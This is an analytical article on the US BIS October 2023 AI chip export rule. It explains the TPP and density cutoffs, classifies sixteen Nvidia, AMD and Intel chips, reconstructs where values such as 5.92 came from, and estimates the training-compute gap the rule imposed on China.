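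BIS wrote that Note 2 was meant to keep the new parameters from covering more and more non-data-center chips over time. The note does this for the density cutoffs, which many gaming chips would otherwise have crossed as manufacturing improved. It does not do this for the 4800 cutoff, which is fixed while gaming cards get faster, and which the RTX 4090 already exceeded when the rule came out. BIS seems to have considered the note unfinished, because it asked the public how to refine the parameters to exclude more chips that raise no concern about large-scale training.

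### Sixteen chips under the rule

The table below applies the cutoffs to sixteen well-known chips. Fifteen were on the market in October 2023. AMD had announced the sixteenth, the MI300X, and released it that December. The TPP figures are based on the manufacturers' dense speeds. Nvidia publishes its die areas, but AMD's are third-party estimates, and there is no reliable public figure for Intel's Gaudi 2.

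| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Paragraph | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | about 2,400 | about 8.7 | .a | license, presumption of denial |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | .a | license, presumption of denial |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 6,900 | unknown | unknown | .a | license, presumption of denial |
| AMD MI250X | 6,130 | about 1,450 | about 4.2 | .a | license, presumption of denial |
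| Nvidia L40S | 5,860 | 609 | 9.6 | .a | license, presumption of denial |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | .a | license, presumption of denial |
| Nvidia L4 | 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | .a | license, presumption of denial |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | .a | notification |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,900 | 609 | 4.8 | .b | notification |
| AMD MI210 | 2,900 | about 724 | about 4.0 | .b | notification |
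| Nvidia A30 | 2,640 | 826 | 3.20 | .b | notification |
| Nvidia A40 | 2,395 | 628 | 3.81 | .b | notification |
| Nvidia RTX 4080 (gaming) | 3,120 | 379 | 8.2 | none | free |
| Nvidia A10 | 2,000 | 628 | 3.18 | none | free |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.45 | none | free |
| Nvidia T4 | 1,040 | 545 | 1.91 | none | free |

The H100 in the table is the server-board version. The slower plug-in card has a density of about 15 and falls in the same class. The A800 and H800 have the same scores as the A100 and H100, so the table leaves them out.

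The uncertain die areas do not affect any chip's class. Density is irrelevant at 4800 TPP or more, so the classes of the Gaudi 2, the MI250X and the MI300X do not depend on die area. (The MI300X's area is hard to determine because AMD stacks eight compute dies on four larger base dies, all with non-planar transistors.) The MI210 would move up to .a only if its die were smaller than about 490 square millimeters, and every estimate is well above that.

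Five of the sixteen would already have met both conditions of the 2022 rule: the MI300X, H100, Gaudi 2, MI250X and A100. BIS added seven more in 2023. Two of these, the L40S and the RTX 4090, have more compute than the A100 but no fast interconnect, so they had been outside the old rule for the same reason as the A800. The other five (the L4, L40, MI210, A30 and A40) had been well below the old compute cutoff. AMD's older MI100, which the 2022 rule had not covered, also fell under .b. Its die measures roughly 750 square millimeters, so its density is just under 4.

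The four uncontrolled chips fall outside 3A090 for different reasons. The T4 is too slow to be covered at any performance density. The V100 was Nvidia's best training chip in 2017, but its die is too large for its speed to meet the density cutoff. The RTX 4080 is faster than both and has a much higher performance density, and it would fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia marketed it for data centers. The A10 narrowly misses the cutoffs.

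### Close calls

Several chips lie very close to one of the cutoffs, but for most of them it turns out not to matter.

The A40 has a dense 16-bit speed of 149.7 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2395. That is 0.2 percent below the 2400 minimum in .b.1, but the chip still falls under paragraph .b because its density of 3.81 satisfies .b.2, which starts at 1600 TPP.

The A30's density is almost exactly at the 3.2 cutoff, and which side it falls on depends on rounding. Nvidia's data sheet lists 165 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 661 trillion at 4 bits. The first figure leads to a TPP of 2640 and a density of 3.196, and the second to 2644 and 3.201. The highest value counts, so the A30 meets .b.2. It would be covered even with a density just below 3.2, because a TPP above 2400 puts the chip in .b.1 at any density from 1.6 up.

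The A30 has a low performance density because Nvidia makes it from the same die as the A100 but enables only 56 processing blocks instead of 108. This cuts both its TPP and its performance density by almost half.

The A10 does fall outside paragraph .b, though narrowly. Its TPP of 2000 is below 2400, so only .b.2 could apply, and that requires a density of at least 3.2, while the A10's is 3.18. Its die, a partly disabled version of the A40's, measures 628.4 square millimeters. If the die had measured 625 or less, the A10 would have been in paragraph .b. A chip with the same die and a TPP of 2011 would also have needed a notification. Nvidia put the A10 on the market in 2021, more than two years before BIS published the cutoffs, so it cannot have designed the chip around them.

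The L4 replaced the A10 in much of Nvidia's range and has a slightly lower TPP. Both are single data-center cards with 24 gigabytes of memory and no NVLink. Nvidia could sell the A10 in China without notifying the US government, but needed a license for the L4, which it would probably not get. The rule treated the two chips differently only because the L4's die is less than half as large.

There is some case for treating the L4 and the A10 differently. BIS said it was worried that a buyer could combine many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. The L4 draws at most 72 watts and the A10 150, so a data center with a fixed power supply can hold about twice as much L4 computing power. But the L4 reads its memory at 300 gigabytes per second, half the A10's rate, and many AI tasks are limited by memory more than by arithmetic. Matching the TPP of one H100 would take about eight L4s,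 which would have to communicate through their servers' ordinary PCIe connections. BIS described the data-center chips in .a as "the most powerful", but the L4 plainly isn't one of those and is in .a because its computing power is high for its size.

The L40 and the L40S fall into different classes, although Nvidia uses the same die for both, with the same number of processing blocks switched on. The difference comes from their published specifications, because BIS assumes the highest speed that the manufacturer claims. Nvidia's data sheets give a dense 8-bit speed of 733 trillion operations per second for the L40S and 362 trillion for the L40. The L40S therefore has a TPP of about 5860 and falls under .a, while the L40 has about 2900 and falls under .b.

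### Checking the arithmetic against Nvidia's list

A class calculated from a data sheet is unofficial, and BIS did not publish a list of chips by name. The closest thing to one is in Nvidia's reports to its investors.

On October 17, 2023, Nvidia named seven products that would need licenses: the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. Five weeks later, Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023) added the L4, and its annual report repeated the list of eight. By the arithmetic above, all eight fall under .a or .b, and none of the four chips outside both is on the list.

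It is unclear from the filings why Nvidia added the L4 five weeks after its first list, since the rule had not changed in between. Nvidia introduced that list with "including but not limited to", so it may have left out the L4 as a minor product. Or its lawyers may have started with chips that had a high TPP and calculated the densities of the small ones only later.

The A30 and the A40 never appeared on the list, although both belong in .b. Their absence is weak evidence against the calculation, because the longer list is also introduced with "including" and contains the L40, which is in the same class. Nvidia more likely left the two chips out because they no longer mattered much to investors. Both belong to its Ampere generation, and the November filing describes data-center sales of that generation as declining and near their end.

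The early notice of October 23, 2023 provides a stronger check because it covered only data-center products with a TPP of 4800 or more. According to Export Compliance Daily, Nvidia named five: the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The three other products on the longer list are absent, as expected. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, and the L4 has a TPP far below 4800 and falls under .a because of its density. The L40's absence supports its data-sheet TPP of about 2900, since one might otherwise suspect that its TPP matched the L40S's.

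Nvidia also reported in its filing that sales of the covered products to China and the other affected destinations had brought in about 20 to 25 percent of its data-center revenue over the preceding few quarters. Data-center revenue in the quarter that ended on October 29, 2023 was $14.5 billion, so that share would be roughly $2.9 to $3.6 billion. Nvidia expected these sales to fall significantly in the next quarter, but it expected growth elsewhere to more than offset the decline.

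### CSET's classification of more than 100 chips

CSET did the same exercise with a much larger set of more than 100 chips. It collected each chip's TPP, die area and intended use, then sorted the chips into three groups: those that need a regular license, those eligible for the notification exception, and those free of control. CSET concluded that BIS now controlled many more chips than before, including fast gaming cards and slower data-center products, and so had gone well beyond the chips needed to train the most advanced models.

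They warned companies not to use the table for compliance. For some chips they could not find a die area, so they could not calculate a density. This makes no difference for a data-center chip with a TPP above 4800. A single-die chip between 2400 and 4800 is at least in .b, but could be in .a. Between 1600 and 2400, a chip with no known die area could be in .a, .b or neither, as the L4, the A40 and the A10 show.

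Companies faced the same problem. A distributor could look up a chip's speed in a brochure but often had to ask the manufacturer for the die size. This was a greater burden for resellers with mixed stock than for Nvidia.

### The April 2024 corrections

BIS published corrections to the rule, which took effect on April 4, 2024, but they did not change the cutoffs or the technical notes that define TPP and density. Under those notes, exporters should still take a chip's highest speed from what the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure", presumably a typo for "in a manual or brochure".

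The changes in Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) mostly concerned the chips in the middle. BIS split the notification exception in two. The old name, NAC, now applied only to shipments that require a notification, and a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covered those that do not. BIS also made clear that the notification requirement covers shipments to Chinese companies abroad. CSET had read the 2023 rule as requiring no license for an RTX 4090 shipped to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam. Under the corrected text, the exporter had to notify BIS first because Baidu has its headquarters in China.

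Another correction filled a gap in ECCN 4A090, the counterpart of 3A090 for computers that contain controlled chips. BIS had accidentally left paragraph .b blank, so from November 2023 to April 2024 the entry listed servers with .a chips but not servers with .b chips such as the L40 or the A30. BIS had clearly meant to include them, since the entry already allowed exporters to use the notification exception for them.

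A third mistake had loosened some controls, contrary to the rule's purpose. When BIS moved computers and certain other products containing controlled AI chips into new paragraphs labeled .z, it dropped older national security controls on them. Some computers that had needed a license for nearly every country except Canada now needed one only for the countries covered by the chip rule if they contained an AI chip from 3A090. An exporter could in principle have loosened the controls on a computer by adding a restricted chip to it. BIS restored the older controls.

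The corrections also eased license review under two parts of the regulations, on end uses and on the activities of US persons, where BIS had presumed denial for chips bound for China. BIS would now decide case by case for all 3A090 chips except data-center chips under paragraph .a, and it called the others "less sensitive". This gave exporters of .b chips and fast gaming cards a somewhat better chance of a license under those parts, and it distinguished the two paragraphs more sharply than the 2023 text had.

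Several entries in the October 2023 rule referred to a "Note 4 to 3A090" that did not exist. BIS explained that a draft had contained a Note 4, which it removed before publication without updating the references. It deleted the references in April 2024 but left a similar flaw in Note 3, which refers to chips "excluded from ECCN 3A090 under Note 2 or 3" although Note 3 excludes nothing. The simplest explanation is that the draft had two notes exempting chips, and that BIS dropped one late and renumbered the rest. If so, BIS had at some point planned to exempt another group of chips, which it has not identified.

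## Why 1600, and why densities of 5.92, 3.2 and 1.6

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote its AI chip rule in October 2023, it kept 4800 as the main cutoff for total processing performance (TPP). It added TPP cutoffs of 1600 and 2400 and performance density cutoffs of 1.6, 3.2 and 5.92. BIS explained its goals but did not show how it arrived at any of these five new numbers. Analysts have suggested reasons for some of them. Arithmetic can rule out several explanations, but it cannot prove that BIS used any of the others.

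### What BIS said

In the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the new cutoffs in one sentence, saying the change was necessary to control chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". BIS also wanted to stop buyers from replacing a restricted chip with many small ones, and to monitor chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large systems. These are good reasons for a lower TPP cutoff and some measure of density, but they would support a cutoff of 1500 or 2000 just as well as 1600.

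BIS revised the criteria with help from its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts. At the briefing on November 6, 2023, Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler thanked the committee for its "tremendous help" with the definition of TPP. The edited text of her remarks, published in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter as *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, contains no reason for any of the cutoff values.

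A&O Shearman's *U.S. Clarifies and Strengthens Restrictions on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023), a law firm's account of the briefing, gives an argument for measuring density. Manufacturers cut chips from wafers of limited size, so a chip's density is related to the computing power of the whole wafer. A wafer cut into 60 large chips has about the same total TPP as one cut into 200 small chips of the same density, but a rule based on TPP alone would treat the two batches very differently.

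BIS may have told its advisory committees more than it told the public. A commenter on the 2022 rule asked it to publish the policy reasons for its existing electronics and computer controls, or at least to show them to the committees. BIS replied that it tries to share the background and basis of its controls with the committees, particularly in closed sessions. The question was about controls in general, but some committee members may well know where 5.92 came from.

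Dropping the interconnect test was enough to control Nvidia's A800 and H800, because both have TPPs above 4800. Export Compliance Daily reported that administration officials said the new density threshold would capture them. Both chips do exceed 5.92, but this explanation is misleading because the density threshold wasn't needed to control them.

BIS also expected about 3,000 notifications a year under the new exception, a lighter procedure than licensing, but only 200 additional license applications. The notifications would cover both the middle band and the fastest gaming chips, and BIS did not say how many it expected for each.

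### Why 1600 could not stand alone

CSET gives the most useful explanation of 1600. Its analysts inferred that officials worried that Chinese companies would train large models on greater numbers of slower chips, each below 4800, and wanted to lower the cutoff to 1600 to cover slower data-center products. But 1600 alone would also have covered discontinued data-center chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. CSET thinks BIS added performance density and the data-center criterion to exclude these chips.

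For example, Nvidia's V100 from 2017 and L4 from 2023 have nearly the same TPP, but their densities are 2.45 and 6.6, so a density cutoff anywhere between those values separates the old chip from the new one. A density cutoff alone would not spare gaming chips, which can be as dense as the newest data-center products, so BIS also needed the data-center criterion.

CSET's inference explains why BIS would combine a low TPP cutoff with other tests, but not why it chose 1600. The chips then on sale do little to explain that choice, because none of the sixteen compared earlier would change class if BIS had chosen 1200 or 1900 instead. The L4 has the lowest TPP of those that BIS controlled, and the T4, at 1040, has too low a density to be controlled even under a lower TPP cutoff.

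The 1600 cutoff limits how much a buyer can gain by combining small chips. A data-center chip with a TPP of 1599 is not controlled at any density. A little over three such chips match the TPP of one A100, and about ten match an H100. If BIS had set the lower cutoff at 800, the buyer would have needed twice as many chips, with twice as many connections between them. Such a calculation would fit BIS's stated aim, but BIS did not publish one.

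BIS did not think the cutoffs had solved the problem. Kendler said at the briefing that they limit individual chips, while developers can reach the same capabilities by networking many chips together. In the rule, BIS asked for technical ways to prevent this. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely with one another, but could exchange data with the outside world at only 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. BIS might exempt such a product from the chip controls.

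Another possible purpose of the density rule is to keep companies from shipping chiplets (small dies meant to be combined in one package) to China for final assembly. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis raised it on ChinaTalk's *New Export Controls!*, a podcast recorded so soon after the announcement that its host called the opinions in it half-baked. The rule would catch only some of these shipments. Half an A100 would have a TPP of about 2500 and the same density as the whole chip, so it would fall under paragraph .a, the strictest class. But four dies with a TPP of 1250 each would all be below 1600, and together they would reach 5000. BIS would have to use other parts of its regulations to stop that shipment.

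### The die areas at which the cutoffs meet

Each density cutoff sets a TPP limit that rises with die size. The table shows how fast a data-center chip can be at various die sizes. These figures are calculated from the rule's text, and BIS did not publish them.

| Die area (mm²) | Free of control below a TPP of | Outside paragraph .a below a TPP of |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1600 | 1600 |
| 400 | 1600 | 2368 |
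| 500 | 1600 | 2960 |
| 600 | 1920 | 3552 |
| 750 | 2400 | 4440 |
| 811 | 2400 | 4800 |
| 858 (largest single exposure) | 2400 | 4800 |
| 1716 (two dies of 858) | about 2745 | 4800 |

The last column stops rising at 811 square millimeters, because 4800 divided by 5.92 is 810.8. A chip reaches the density cutoff before 4800 TPP if its die is smaller than that, and after it if the die is larger.

A single die cannot be much larger than that, because the printing limit is about 858 square millimeters. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, note that Nvidia's chips often came close to this limit before it moved to multi-die designs with the Blackwell generation in 2024. So for most single-die chips, density decides whether they fall under paragraph .a, and the 4800 cutoff matters mainly for the very largest dies and for multi-die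 packages.

If BIS took both 4800 and 5.92 from the A100, the two lines would meet near the largest printable die even if BIS hadn't intended it. The A100's die measures 826 square millimeters, which is already close to the limit. Since 4800 is slightly below the A100's TPP and 5.92 is slightly below its density, dividing the first by the second gives an area close to 826. The meeting point therefore doesn't establish that BIS chose 5.92 to match the limit.

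The middle column shows how much silicon area a chip needs to avoid control altogether. At a TPP of 1600, it needs more than 500 square millimeters to get its density below 3.2. Just under 2400, it needs about 750. At 2400 the lower density cutoff of 1.6 also applies, and the required area doubles to more than 1500, which is larger than any ordinary single die.

Designers could in principle lower a chip's density by enlarging its die with slow or idle circuits, but they would get fewer chips from each wafer and lose a larger share of them to defects. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 rules, illustrates the effect of defects with a wafer that has 20 random ones. A wafer of iPhone processors, about 98 square millimeters each, would lose 20 of 600 chips and yield 97 percent. A wafer of A100s would lose 20 of 66 and yield 70 percent. Padding would cost somewhat less than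 this suggests, since a defect in an idle area does no harm, but it would still be an expensive way to avoid a notification.

Manufacturers can get around the printing limit by stitching neighboring exposures together or by packaging many dies tightly. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) describes devices made these ways that are larger than 10,000 square millimeters. A device that size could have a TPP of almost 16,000 and still have a density below 1.6. It would need a license only because BIS applies the 4800 cutoff regardless of density.

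### Where 5.92 came from

Of the new numbers, 5.92 looks the most like the result of a calculation, because it is not round. Rhodium Group pointed out that it is just below the A100's density of 6.04. The A100 was almost certainly the reference point, because BIS had also set 4800 slightly below that chip's TPP. However, 6.0, 5.9 and 5.8 are also just below 6.04, so this does not explain why BIS chose exactly 5.92.

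Several calculations seem plausible at first:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| The A100's TPP divided by its die area (4992 ÷ 826) | 6.04 |
| 4800 divided by the H100's die area (4800 ÷ 814) | 5.90 |
| 4800 divided by the A100's die area (4800 ÷ 826) | 5.81 |
| 4800 divided by the largest printable area (4800 ÷ 858) | 5.59 |
| The A100's density minus 2 percent | 5.92 |
| The A100's 16-bit speed per square millimeter, cut to two decimals, times 16 | 5.92 |

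The first four fail. The third would have been the natural choice if BIS had wanted the two cutoffs to agree exactly for a chip of the A100's size, but the actual cutoffs don't quite agree. If Nvidia slowed an A100 to a TPP of 4799, its density would be 5.81, and it would move from paragraph .a to the middle band. A density cutoff of 5.81 would have kept it in .a.

Taking 2 percent off the A100's density gives 5.92, but there is no obvious reason to choose that margin. By comparison, the 4800 cutoff is almost 4 percent below the A100's TPP.

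The last calculation is the best candidate. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 826 square millimeters, or 0.3777 trillion per square millimeter. Cutting that off after two decimals gives 0.37, and multiplying by 16 bits gives 5.92. The 4800 cutoff seems to have been set in a similar way, by rounding the A100's 16-bit speed down from 312 to 300 and multiplying by 16. Conventional rounding would have given 0.38 and a cutoff of 6.08, slightly above the A100's own density. Starting from the 8-bit speed doesn't give 5.92 either, since 0.755 is cut to 0.75, and multiplying by 8 gives exactly 6.

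All the other cutoffs also turn into round numbers when divided by 16:

| Cutoff | Divided by 16 |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4800 | 300 trillion operations per second |
| TPP of 2400 | 150 trillion |
| TPP of 1600 | 100 trillion |
| Density of 5.92 | 0.37 trillion per mm² |
| Density of 3.2 | 0.2 trillion per mm² |
| Density of 1.6 | 0.1 trillion per mm² |

Drafters working directly in TPP would more likely have chosen round numbers such as 1500, 2500 and 5000, with densities of 1.5, 3 and 6. The simplest explanation is that they thought in 16-bit speeds, the usual way to compare training chips at the time, and converted them to TPP at the end.

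This is a reconstruction that BIS has not confirmed in the rule or in the published account of the briefing. The match could be luck, because 1 in 16 two-decimal numbers is a multiple of 0.16, and anyone who tries enough formulas will eventually get 5.92. Coincidence is less likely than those odds suggest because the same procedure also gives 4800 from the same chip.

Another part of the rule points to the A100. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of orders from companies based in China and other arms-embargoed destinations for products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The A100 has high-bandwidth memory and about 54 billion transistors. BIS seems to have used the A100 as its reference even though, by October 2023, Nvidia was already selling the H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

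### The two lower densities

The density cutoffs of 3.2 and 1.6 equal 0.2 and 0.1 trillion 16-bit operations per second per square millimeter. BIS may simply have picked round numbers below the A100's 0.37. The TPP cutoffs of 2400 and 1600 are also simple fractions of 4800, a half and a third.

Nvidia's A30 has a density of almost exactly 3.2, but that is weak evidence that BIS took the cutoff from it. The A30's TPP puts it in the middle band anyway, so BIS had no need to fit the cutoff to it. The A10 falls just on the other side, so one could as easily claim that BIS chose 3.2 to spare the A10. Since the cutoff is based on a round number, 0.2, it could have landed near both chips by chance.

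The 1.6 cutoff matters only for packages with several dies. At a TPP of 2400, even the largest printable die has a density of 2.8, so BIS could have chosen any value up to 2.8 without changing the result for single-die chips. Two dies of the maximum size reach a density of 1.6 at a combined TPP of about 2745, and three reach it at about 4100. A package with a TPP just under 4800 would need nearly 3000 square millimeters of die area, or at least four dies, to stay out of the middle band. BIS may have wanted to leave room for large packages made with old technology, or it may just have halved 3.2.

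These limits are best checked against the text of the rule, because CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) gives the upper density limit in one part of the middle band as 2.92 instead of 5.92. By that figure, a chip with a TPP of 3000 and a density of 3 would not need a notification, but under the rule it does.

### What industry objected to

Many comments on the 2022 rule were about how to calculate the score, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed them with the new definition of TPP. One commenter complained that BIS's older controls on computers used a different performance measure with different limits. BIS replied that the older measure adds up the performance of many chips, while 3A090 covers a single chip.

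Within days of BIS publishing the new numbers, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for almost all of the US chip industry's revenue, warned against "overly broad, unilateral controls", as CSIS reported. It followed with detailed objections in January 2024.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) objects most directly to the 5.92 density cutoff. The association noted that BIS does not control non-data-center chips below 4800 TPP, and concluded that BIS must regard any chip below 4800 as less powerful. It saw no logical reason, on national security grounds or otherwise, to deny the notification exception to data-center chips below 4800 TPP because their density is 5.92 or more. It asked BIS to open the exception to these chips, which would help makers of small, efficient products.

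The association has a point about chips like the L4, which BIS treats as strictly as an H100 although it is much slower. But it leaves out BIS's reason for measuring density, which was to stop buyers from combining small chips. With the H100's density of 19.4, a company could get a TPP of 4799 from a die of about 247 square millimeters. Under the association's proposal, the company could offer this chip to Chinese data centers after notifying BIS, and a buyer would need only three or four to match the TPP of an H100. BIS could still object to each sale, so for such chips the proposal would have replaced a published cutoff with a case-by-case review, whose criteria the association itself criticized as unclear.

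The association also objected to controls on slower products in general. It argued that such controls give foreign competitors a larger market, which can justify more investment, whereas restricting only the most advanced technology leaves them little commercial reason to make the huge investment needed to catch up. This is an argument against a cutoff as low as 1600, though the association did not propose another number. BIS had answered a similar concern from 2022 by saying it would monitor Chinese suppliers and adjust the controls as warranted.

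The association asked BIS to update controls as technology changes and to remove them where appropriate, but it did not ask for a formula tying the cutoffs to technical progress. BIS had already said that it would review its controls regularly and that numerical parameters might need reevaluation over time, but it had not committed to a schedule. Such reviews matter because chips improve quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a product line with half the TPP of a fixed cutoff would reach the cutoff in less than a year and a half.

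When BIS asked the public how to refine the parameters, it also asked how to define chips "not designed or marketed" for data centers more precisely. The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested discussing new technical parameters in the advisory committee and proposed two changes in the meantime:

- an exemption for chips sold from stock to the general public that users can install without substantial help, modeled on an existing exemption for software;
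- a definition of a data center as a facility that gives shared access to applications and data through a complex infrastructure of networks, computing and storage.

The first would probably have exempted gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 from the notification requirement. The second would have helped companies that sell chips for running AI models in shops, factories or vehicles. After the April 2024 corrections, exporters still could not use the notification exception for data-center chips in paragraph .a.

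*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (2025) later gave a more technical answer to BIS's question. It compared theoretical computing speed, which TPP measures, with combined measures that also account for a chip's architecture. The combined measures predicted performance on real workloads much better, with a spread of results up to 42.4 times narrower. The paper also discusses how regulators could specify gaming chips whose design limits their usefulness for AI, instead of relying on how a company markets them.

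## What capability gap the 2023 cutoffs were meant to keep

The A100's specifications explain most of the numbers in the October 2023 rule, but not how far behind the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted Chinese AI developers to be. Officials described that aim several times, but neither BIS nor the White House gave a numerical target, and no other official seems to have given one publicly.

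### The aim as officials described it

President Biden's national security adviser set out the general policy in a speech three weeks before the first chip rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He thought the country could no longer take this approach and "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, among other technologies.

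Kevin Wolf, an export control lawyer and former Commerce official, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. Under a sliding scale, the government can relax a control whenever American technology moves ahead, but the goal of a lead "as large as possible" gives it no point at which to do so.

In the preamble to the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told a commenter who had quoted Sullivan's speech that its controls were consistent with the policy he had described. BIS mainly wanted to keep China from training frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, for use in war. Its examples include unmanned combat systems, cyberattacks, automatic target recognition and guidance for hypersonic weapons. Another commenter objected that China's military relies mainly on older chips made in China. BIS conceded that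 this may be true of some weapons, but called advanced chips critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons.

BIS did not say how large a training run it wanted to prevent, or how long it hoped to delay one. Two weeks after the rule's release, Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but the order did not connect this number to the chip cutoffs.

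Analysts disagreed about how ambitious the 2022 controls were. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* described them as an attempt to dramatically slow, if not freeze, China's development. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers* thought the government wanted to roll back what China could already do, and CSIS's October 2022 analysis said the same. The "roll back" reading fits chip factories better than chips, because BIS cut off equipment and servicing for production lines already running, while Chinese companies that owned A100s could keep using them.

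### The gap in October 2023

Officials gave no target for the capability gap, but the cutoffs imply a ratio of about 6.6 in total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's H100, the best chip on general sale outside China, had a TPP of about 15,800. Given the size limit on a single die, the best single-die data-center chip that an exporter could send to China without a license or a notification could have a TPP of just under 2400, or 48 percent of an A100's. Under the 2022 rule there had been no gap in TPP, since the H800 matched the H100.

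The gap looks smaller when measured in product generations. Nvidia's main data-center chips were the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022, and the limit of 2400 is slightly above the V100's TPP of 2000. So when BIS released the rule, the chips that could be sold to China without restriction were about two generations behind, which is roughly what the abandoned sliding scale would have required. The cutoffs could produce a larger lead only if BIS left them in place while chips improved.

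A worked example shows what a gap of 6.6 means for a developer. Suppose a training run takes 2 × 10^25 operations, about what outside researchers have estimated for OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest public model in October 2023. The developer wants to finish in 90 days (7.776 million seconds) and achieves 40 percent utilization, meaning that the chips average 40 percent of their peak speed. Then:

**chips needed = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × seconds)**

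An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that peak, it completes about 3.08 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so finishing the run in that time takes about 6,500 H100s. The last column below shows how long the run would take with 6,500 chips of each kind.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillions per second) | Chips needed for 90 days | Time with 6,500 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
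| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 6,500 | 90 days |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 20,600 | 285 days |
| Just under 4800 TPP (notification) | 300 | 21,400 | 297 days |
| Just under 2400 TPP (free) | 150 | 42,900 | 593 days |
| Nvidia V100 (free) | 125 | 51,400 | 712 days |

The two chips described only by their TPP are hypothetical, and the one just under 4800 would also need a die large enough to stay in the middle band. According to a Chinese commentary that Worldcrunch published in English, training a current model on chips like the V100 would take years and have almost no practical value. That is about right for a developer with at most 6,500 chips, but a developer could buy eight times as many.

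OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, so a cluster of more than 20,000 chips was feasible. A cluster of 42,900 chips would have been considerably larger, but not out of reach for a government or a company like Alibaba.

### What the chip count leaves out

The calculation assumes that 42,900 slow chips work together as efficiently as 6,500 fast ones. In practice, the slow chips would spend more time exchanging data. If utilization fell from 40 to 30 percent, the run would need about 57,200 of them. Failures would also be more frequent. If each chip stops the run once every 50,000 hours on average, the developer has to restart from a saved copy about every eight hours with 6,500 chips and about every 70 minutes with 42,900.

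At their maximum ratings, 6,500 H100s draw about 4.6 megawatts and 51,400 V100s about 15.4. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the V100s would cost roughly $2.3 million more to power over 90 days, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. The developer would have more trouble finding a site with enough power and paying for the extra servers, switches and cables than paying for the electricity.

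The 6.6-fold gap measures only arithmetic, and differences in memory and interconnect bandwidth could make the practical gap larger or smaller. The V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, against 80 for the H100, so a developer would have to spread a large model over more V100s. But the cutoffs don't limit memory or interconnect bandwidth. A company could design a new chip just under 2400 TPP with as much of both as an H100, which would make a large cluster much easier to run.

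The cutoffs make training more expensive or slower, but not impossible. Even if a chip at the free limit cost half as much as an H100, the chips for the example run would cost more than three times as much as the H100s they replaced. A developer who accepted a delay instead of buying more chips would need almost 20 months. The commentary in Worldcrunch put the interval between generations of large models at about half a year, so the finished model would be about three generations old. Sullivan had praised export controls for imposing costs on adversaries, though he was speaking of Russia.

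The gap also affects what developers can do with a finished model. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from a law and economics research center, quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expected the controls to work largely by reducing how much AI China can run. A company trains a model once but runs it for every user, so slow chips put it at a disadvantage each time the model answers.

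### The case for leaving the cutoffs alone

A fixed cutoff gets stricter without further action by BIS. If the best chips outside China keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years, the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data-center line, then after *t* years:

**gap = 6.6 × 2^(t ÷ 1.43)**

A gap of 6.6 would grow to 28 in three years. With a fixed cutoff, BIS would not have to predict which chips will matter, and exporters would have a stable number to work with. But Rhodium Group warned chipmakers that BIS might change the cutoffs after seeing how the industry worked around them.

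The formula assumes that Chinese developers can get nothing better than the cutoffs allow, which was already untrue in October 2023. SemiAnalysis estimated that they had bought hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s, and 100,000 A800s would be enough for almost five of the example runs at once. BIS knew that buyers stockpile, and had refused to delay the 2022 rule by six months partly because Chinese companies would have used the time to buy chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. But a stockpile falls further behind new chips each year, so it only delays the effect of a fixed cutoff.

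Smuggling keeps adding to the stock. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, three men allegedly bought $390 million of servers with banned Nvidia chips from Dell and Supermicro under false pretenses and moved them to Malaysia. CSIS infers a larger trade from cases like this but does not estimate its size.

Chinese chips are a more lasting problem for the argument. Once a Chinese company can make a chip faster than the cutoff, the gap depends on that chip rather than on the rule. Huawei was selling its Ascend 910B by late 2023, and common estimates of its speed imply a TPP of about 5,100. Measured against that chip, the gap was a factor of about 3 instead of 6.6.

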